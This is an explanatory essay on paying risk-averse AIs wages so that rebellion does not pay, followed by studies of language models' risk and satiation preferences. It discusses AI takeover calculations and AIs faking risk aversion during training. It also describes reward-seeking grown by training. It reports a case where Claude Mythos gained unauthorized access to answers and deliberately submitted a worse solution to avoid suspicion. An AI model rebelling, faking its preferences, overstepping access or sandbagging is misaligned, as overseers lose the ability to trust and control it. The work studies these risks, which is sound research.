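An AI could also accept its wages today and rebel once it is stronger. With constant absolute risk aversion, past wages do not make the AI less likely to rebel if it can keep its savings after a failed rebellion, because it makes the same choice whether it has $100 or $1 million. If it would lose everything in a failed rebellion, its savings give it a reason not to rebel. An AI with α = 0.01 and $800 in an account has a utility of 0.9997. If it is sure that people will leave the account alone as long as it does not rebel, it rebels only if its chance of success is above 99.97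 percent.

### Promises that an AI can't check

AIs have good reasons to doubt that people will pay them. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and users often make AIs offers they don't intend to honor. Mallen adds that an AI might suspect that developers implanted its memories of earlier payments, or expect them to stop paying once they no longer need its trust.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that developers should actually pay AIs, starting during training, and should tell them about the payments through channels never used for false offers. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to grant AIs' reasonable requests, or the law could let AIs own property and make contracts. Small payments are also easier to promise credibly, because an AI can see that people would lose little by keeping their word. A linear AI has more reason to doubt a promise of half the universe.

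Paying the AI in advance would require less trust from it than a promise to pay later, since it could check its account or spend some of the money. But if the AI spends everything on paperclips, it has no money left to lose, so the payment would no longer deter it from rebelling unless a failed rebellion also meant losing the paperclips.

### Rivals, threats and disasters

If developers can hire an AI for $394, a foreign government or a rival AI might be able to hire it too. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. If it sees a 51 percent chance that its developers will pay $394, and at most a 50 percent chance that an outsider will pay, it turns down the outsider even if the outsider offers the universe. It also has to consider that the outsider's message may be a test by its developers. But if developers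 break their promises, an outsider with a better reputation could win the AI over for a few hundred dollars.

An outsider could also threaten to destroy whatever the AI has unless the AI helps them. Developers can respond by threatening to stop its pay. Their threat may be more believable because they can watch the AI more closely and carry out the threat more easily. But an AI that obeys for this reason cooperates partly out of fear, and might look for a way to escape both the developers and the outsider.

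A rival could change how much extra resources are worth to an AI. Suppose the AI needs $1 million to survive a conflict with another AI, and any smaller sum is useless. A guaranteed $394 then has no value to it, and it accepts any gamble that might bring in $1 million. If smaller sums can provide a tenth of its possible utility, it cooperates in return for several hundred dollars only if payment is more than about ten times as likely as a successful seizure. Training an AI in a peaceful setting might therefore not prepare it for such a conflict.

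An AI may cooperate even when taking over could prevent a disaster it fears. Suppose an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will make 2,000 red paperclips unless it takes over. A takeover would succeed half the time, so rebelling cuts the risk to 10 percent. But if the AI cooperates and receives its $394, it can make 394 blue paperclips, which offset 98 percent of the disaster's harm to it. It expects to be paid with a probability of 51 percent, so the chance of a disaster without payment is 9.8 percent, low enough that the AI still cooperates. Thornley and MacAskill find that unpredictable long-run effects of cooperating also matter little. In an example where a successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, protecting against any amount of such uncertainty takes only enough resources to make 0.23 extra paperclips.

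The same fear can make an AI unsafe if its only final goal is human welfare. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people but slightly increase the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against giving this kind of risk aversion to an AI that aims to maximize welfare unconstrained by rules and instructions.

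### Whether the preference lasts

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but its risk aversion has to hold when it could gain control of the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on hypothetical prizes of up to $100. At astronomical stakes, the model then chose the safe option about 70 percent of the time, up from about 2 percent but still far from reliable. Training can also overshoot or have side effects. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that one of their four models became too cautious in some tests, and that all four became more inclined toward immediate rewards.

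An AI that already had an ambitious goal might fake risk aversion during training. Thornley and MacAskill think this is less likely than faking obedience, because an AI may learn risk aversion before it understands its situation well enough to deceive anyone. Developers also have a wider range of acceptable goals to aim for, since even an AI that wants paperclips can be safe to employ if the way it values them makes it risk-averse about resources.

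Later training could undo the effect by rewarding ambition. To prevent this, Thornley and MacAskill propose paying the AI throughout its ordinary training, with pay that rises faster than its training reward. Suppose α is 0.01, the AI starts with nothing and each point of reward corresponds to 0.1 units of utility. One point then earns $10.54, while nine points earn $230. Each extra dollar corresponds to less reward than the last, so training that maximizes average reward also favors the desired attitude to money. However, the AI could learn to pursue the reward and ignore the money.

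They recommend paying AIs in real money or computing power, although developers could try to train them to want points that cost nothing to provide. An AI might learn to want the points but still value paperclips linearly, in which case the points wouldn't stop it from rebelling to get more paperclips.

### What people would keep

If AIs spend their wages and people receive the rest of what the AIs produce, people's share of that output depends on each copy's wage and productivity:

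| Value of a copy's work per day | Minimum wage at α = 0.01 | 100 times that wage | Minimum wage at α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 99.9% | 89% | unaffordable |
| $5,000 | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 78% |

These figures again assume 50 and 51 percent chances and separate pay for each copy. Adding copies doesn't change people's share if each new copy produces as much as the others. If the copies compete for limited land or energy, as in Korinek's model, each produces less, and even a modest wage could eventually take up most of its output. People would then be better off running fewer copies.

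Paying AIs wages needn't make people slowly lose ownership, as they do when patient AIs save. Thornley and MacAskill point out that a risk-averse AI avoids risky investments, so it has trouble building a fortune. If an investment is equally likely to triple or become worthless, an AI with α = 0.01 puts in only about $23, whether it has $100 or $1 million. Safe returns wouldn't make it dominant either. Suppose its utility from each year's spending has the same shape, with α again 0.01, and it earns 10 percent a year and discounts the future at 1 percent. After saving up about $900, it adds only $90 a year to its wealth, whereas the patient AIs with logarithmic utility in the earlier example increased theirs by 9 percent a year. Alongside such an AI, people whose wealth grew by even 1 percent a year would eventually own nearly everything.

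People could lose everything suddenly. If the AI believes a seizure has a 98 percent chance of success and payment has a 99 percent chance of arriving, $460 is enough to keep it loyal, and people keep almost everything. If it believes the chance of a successful seizure has risen to 99.5 percent, no payment is enough, and people lose everything unless the seizure fails. The human shares of consumption and wealth could both stay close to 100 percent until then, so people couldn't use either to predict the loss.

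## What is known about the preferences of existing AI systems?

Researchers have asked language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Larger models rank the outcomes consistently, and most tested models avoid risk. There is much less evidence on whether they would ever have enough and stop wanting more, and the assumption made about this matters most in the economic models.

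### Do their choices fit a utility function?

If an agent prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a parrot, no set of utility numbers can describe its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such cycles in 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property." They then had the models choose between pairs of outcomes, showing each pair in both orders and allowing only the answers A or B.

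In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if each answer were a coin toss. Smaller models had more cycles and weaker preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility to each outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². A model then prefers x to y with probability

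P = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84 percent of the time. If the averages were twice as far apart and the noise twice as large, it would make exactly the same choices. A lopsided result can therefore mean that a model cares a great deal or that its answers contain little noise.

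These results support the assumption that a utility function can describe an AI's stated choices, but they provide little evidence about the function's shape. A ranking of different amounts of money could reveal satiation, because a satiated model would be indifferent between $1 million and $2 million. But it couldn't distinguish bounded from unbounded utility, since the bounded function 1 − e^(−αx) and the unbounded function log x put all amounts in the same order.

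Indifference is also hard to recognize when a model has to answer A or B. A model that always answers A picks each option half the time when researchers average over both orders of the options, so it looks like a satiated model. Researchers would have to examine the two orders separately to tell them apart.

The choices also have no consequences, since a model that chooses a parrot doesn't receive one. Mazeika and colleagues think that coherence on this scale shows more than repetition, and that value systems have emerged in the models. But a model could give consistent answers by imitating a person with consistent tastes. Its answers alone also don't show whether it would give up anything to get what it says it prefers.

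### Sure things and gambles

Choices between safe and risky options give more information about the shape of utility. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to pick investments. In one example, the choice is between an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent and an expected return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. An investor who values a portfolio at its expected return minus k times its variance picks the second if k is below about 2.3. All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so the choice of developer affects which portfolio a customer gets.

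Researchers can observe such preferences more directly in a language model than in a person. Before each word, or part of a word, the model computes a score u for every possible continuation and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(u_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(u_j/τ)

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. If A and B are the only possible answers and B scores 1 point more, the model picks B 73 percent of the time at τ = 1 and 88 percent at τ = 0.5. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly in models whose inner workings are public and estimated them from repeated choices in the others.

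The models ranked investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in every respect. But moving an option within the list could change its score, and adding a third, clearly inferior investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These effects matter most when a model is close to indifferent between options, as a satiated agent would be.

A model's attitude to risk can also depend on the language of the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two models with survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and found both models more risk-averse than the people. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the models' answers differed more from people's when the prompts were in Chinese than in English.

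The two studies describe risk aversion with different formulas. The 2025 comparison uses the constant-curvature function, which has no satiation point, while Buchanan and Foster assume quadratic utility. A typical quadratic function of money, x − bx²/2, peaks at x = 1/b and then falls, so it gives every risk-averse agent a satiation point. Cautious choices over modest sums can fit either formula, so when researchers extend the fitted curve to much larger sums, their choice of formula determines whether the agent appears to have a satiation point.

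Models may also copy their caution from people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) attributes decision biases in language models to mimicry. In one experiment, the researchers told some models that 75 percent of people had rejected a lottery and told others that 65 percent had accepted it. They also varied the size of the supposed survey, from 43 to 10,583 people. An agent that understood the lottery and had a settled attitude to risk would make the same choice whatever it heard about other people.

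Developers can change a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained one model toward preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Like the other models, it answered in single words, which Buchanan and Foster compare to people's fast intuitive judgments. A model that reasons at length before acting might choose differently.

### When a budget looks like a taste for risk

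An agent may avoid or accept risks because of its situation, even if its utility is linear. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that must stop when their budget runs out. Such problems are called survival bandits.

One example is an AI assistant that tries to maximize a user's total satisfaction. The user leaves if the total falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1 point. A moderately detailed answer has a 90 percent chance of adding 10 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 20. A very detailed answer has a 95 percent chance of adding 10 points and a 5 percent chance of losing 100. The average gains are 1, 7 and 4.5 points respectively, so the moderately detailed answer looks best.

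But suppose the total is 10 and this is the last round. The assistant can't lose more than 10 points, so the averages become 1, 8 and 9, and it gives the very detailed answer. It ignores most of the possible loss of 100, although the user would still suffer all of it. If the total is the same but a thousand rounds remain, the assistant asks for more detail, because even a 5 percent chance of driving the user away would put thousands of future points at risk.

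| Points so far | Rounds left | Best choice | How the assistant appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Very detailed answer | Risk-seeking |
| 200 | 1 | Moderate answer | Risk-neutral |
| 10 | 1,000 | Ask for more detail | Risk-averse |

The assistant has the same preferences in every row. An experimenter who saw only the last row might conclude that its utility is bounded and expect it to accept a modest payment instead of a chance at everything. Similarly, a company's AI agent that avoids risky trades could be protecting its budget, and it might start to gamble when its project is about to end.

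### Do they stop when they have enough?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested satiation more directly by giving language models needs like those of a living body. In one task, a model has to keep a quantity near a target. At each step, the model chooses how much to add, and then the quantity also changes by a random amount between −5 and +3. Since the random change averages −1, the model has to add about 1 unit per step.

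The model earns 1 point for each unit it adds, and loses nothing while the quantity stays within 10 units of the target. At 11 units above the target, it loses 110 points. The task is therefore stricter than a satiable preference, under which extra units would make no difference.

Another task has two goals with diminishing returns. The model can distribute up to 10 units between them at each step, and the reward for each goal rises with the logarithm of its running total. The totals start at 110 and 120, and the model loses points if they drift apart. The best strategy is to put the first 10 units into the smaller total and then divide the rest evenly. If the model put everything into the larger total for all 100 steps, its last 10 units would earn less than 1 point, while it would lose 504 points for the imbalance.

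Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task ten times with two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models often acted sensibly for tens of steps, and sometimes for the whole run. In other runs, they later began to push a quantity far past its target or neglect one of the two goals. They could wait when they had one quantity to regulate, but not when they had two, even though the two were independent.

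Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures systematically resemble runaway optimizers. But the failures are weak evidence that the models had unbounded preferences. An agent that wanted the most points would have stopped adding units, because going past the target lost far more points than it gained. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini failed in the opposite direction, letting the resource grow to its maximum and then taking too little.

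The models may instead have copied their own earlier moves, an explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider. Every prompt included the full record of past actions, although the tasks didn't require it. Researchers could test this by repeating the runs and showing the models only the current state. If the runaway behavior disappeared, it would have come from copying rather than a preference for more. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

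### What training rewards

Developers now improve language models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes behavior like the high-scoring attempts more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both usually lead to the same actions, so good behavior alone isn't enough to tell which one the model has learned.

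In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. Højmark and colleagues did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

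| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version might just have been more responsive to documents of any kind. To check this, Højmark and colleagues used 14 coding tests in which different authorities preferred different programming styles. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader, but their choices between two authorities that weren't graders changed much less.

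In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December 2026 course project, vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two models' training differed in many ways, so it is unclear which difference matters.

A trait can spread during training even if the grader never rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price developed for natural selection. If s measures how much an answer shows the trait, and w is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability, the average level of the trait changes by

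ΔT = Cov(w, s)

as long as the same answer always gets the same s. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait become more likely than the others. Suppose that 20 percent of answers involve guessing what the grader wants, and that training multiplies the probability of these answers by 1.2 and of all others by 0.95. The trait then rises to 24 percent of answers, and the covariance is 0.04.

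Soubki and colleagues trained a small model to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. Training rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a calculation in which a behavior spreads faster if it is already common and scores well compared with other behavior, and it compares predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs.

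Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore why reward-seeking might spread, and suggests that more varied training makes it more likely. Suppose developers divide 10,000 training steps equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be practiced for 100 steps, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

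This selection resembles the spread of self-copying machines through a market, except that developers choose the grader and can change it.

### Would a wish for reward ever run out?

Højmark and colleagues measure whether a model follows the grader's preferences, not how much reward would satisfy it. A model that prefers more reward only up to one full score and a model that always prefers more could both break the promise 87 percent of the time, because breaking it raises the score on the task.

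Whether a model's preference for reward is satiable depends on what the preference covers. A preference for full marks on the current task is satisfied once the tests pass and the grader records the score. If the preference includes certainty that nobody will ever lower the score, the model always has something left to check, like Bostrom's paperclip agent. A preference for as much reward as possible across all the tasks the model will ever do is not satiable, even though each task has a maximum score, because more tasks, more copies of the model and more computers could always increase the total.

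Common training methods compare each attempt with other attempts at the same task. If the grader scores attempts as 0 or 1 and every attempt gets 1, none is better than average, so training doesn't favor any of them. A model that wanted training to reinforce its behavior would therefore need to score higher than its other attempts, not just get a full score.

Højmark and colleagues also distinguish models that want reward for its own sake from models that seek it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals. For the second kind, how much reward is enough depends on the final goal. The researchers' measurements do not separate the two kinds. They cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." The model may have cared about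 something besides its score, or it may have expected a suspicious grader to mark it down.

### An experiment that could tell

Researchers could give an AI something it values, such as computing time to use as it likes, and let it take more at a small cost. The cost is necessary because a satiated agent has no reason to refuse free resources. They would then make the resources a hundred times cheaper and see how much more the AI takes. The table shows what agents with different utility functions would do, with the cost of each unit measured in utility:

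| Utility | Units taken at a cost of 0.001 | At a cost of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable: min(x, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Bounded: 1 − e^(−0.1x) | 46 | 92 |
| Bounded: θ = 2 | 32 | 316 |
| Unbounded: log x | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Unbounded: x | no limit | no limit |

The satiable agent takes the same amount at both costs. The bounded agents take more at the lower cost, but less than a hundred times as much, and the logarithmic agent takes exactly a hundred times as much. Researchers can see this pattern without knowing the scale of the AI's utility, as long as the AI cares about the cost equally throughout. The cost could be, for example, a small loss of quality in work the AI wants to do well.

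To test whether a model's desire for reward can be satisfied, researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method. They could teach each of several copies of the model that the grader has already given it full marks and that breaking a promise will earn it extra points, with the number set at 1, 10 or 1,000 for different copies. A model satisfied with full marks would break the promise equally rarely regardless of the number of extra points.

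Based on the earlier experiments, the researchers should vary the order of the options, make sure that the AI can't run out of resources and have to stop, and leave out the record of its past choices in some runs. They should also tell the AI when it has met its goal, so that it doesn't keep taking resources to make sure. An AI that recognized the test might still hide its preferences. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated a choice between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

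Satiation is easy to detect only if the satiation point is low. An agent with utility min(x, 1,000,000) behaves exactly like a linear agent in any experiment that offers it less than a million units.

It is even harder to tell whether utility has a ceiling. Suppose an agent has 1 unit and can choose between 10 more for certain and a 10 percent chance of a large prize. The satiable agent in the table and the agent with utility 1 − e^(−0.1x) refuse the gamble however large the prize is. The linear agent accepts it if the prize is above 100 units, and the logarithmic agent accepts it only if the prize is above about 26 billion. No laboratory could offer a real prize that large, and a hypothetical one would show only what the AI says it would do.
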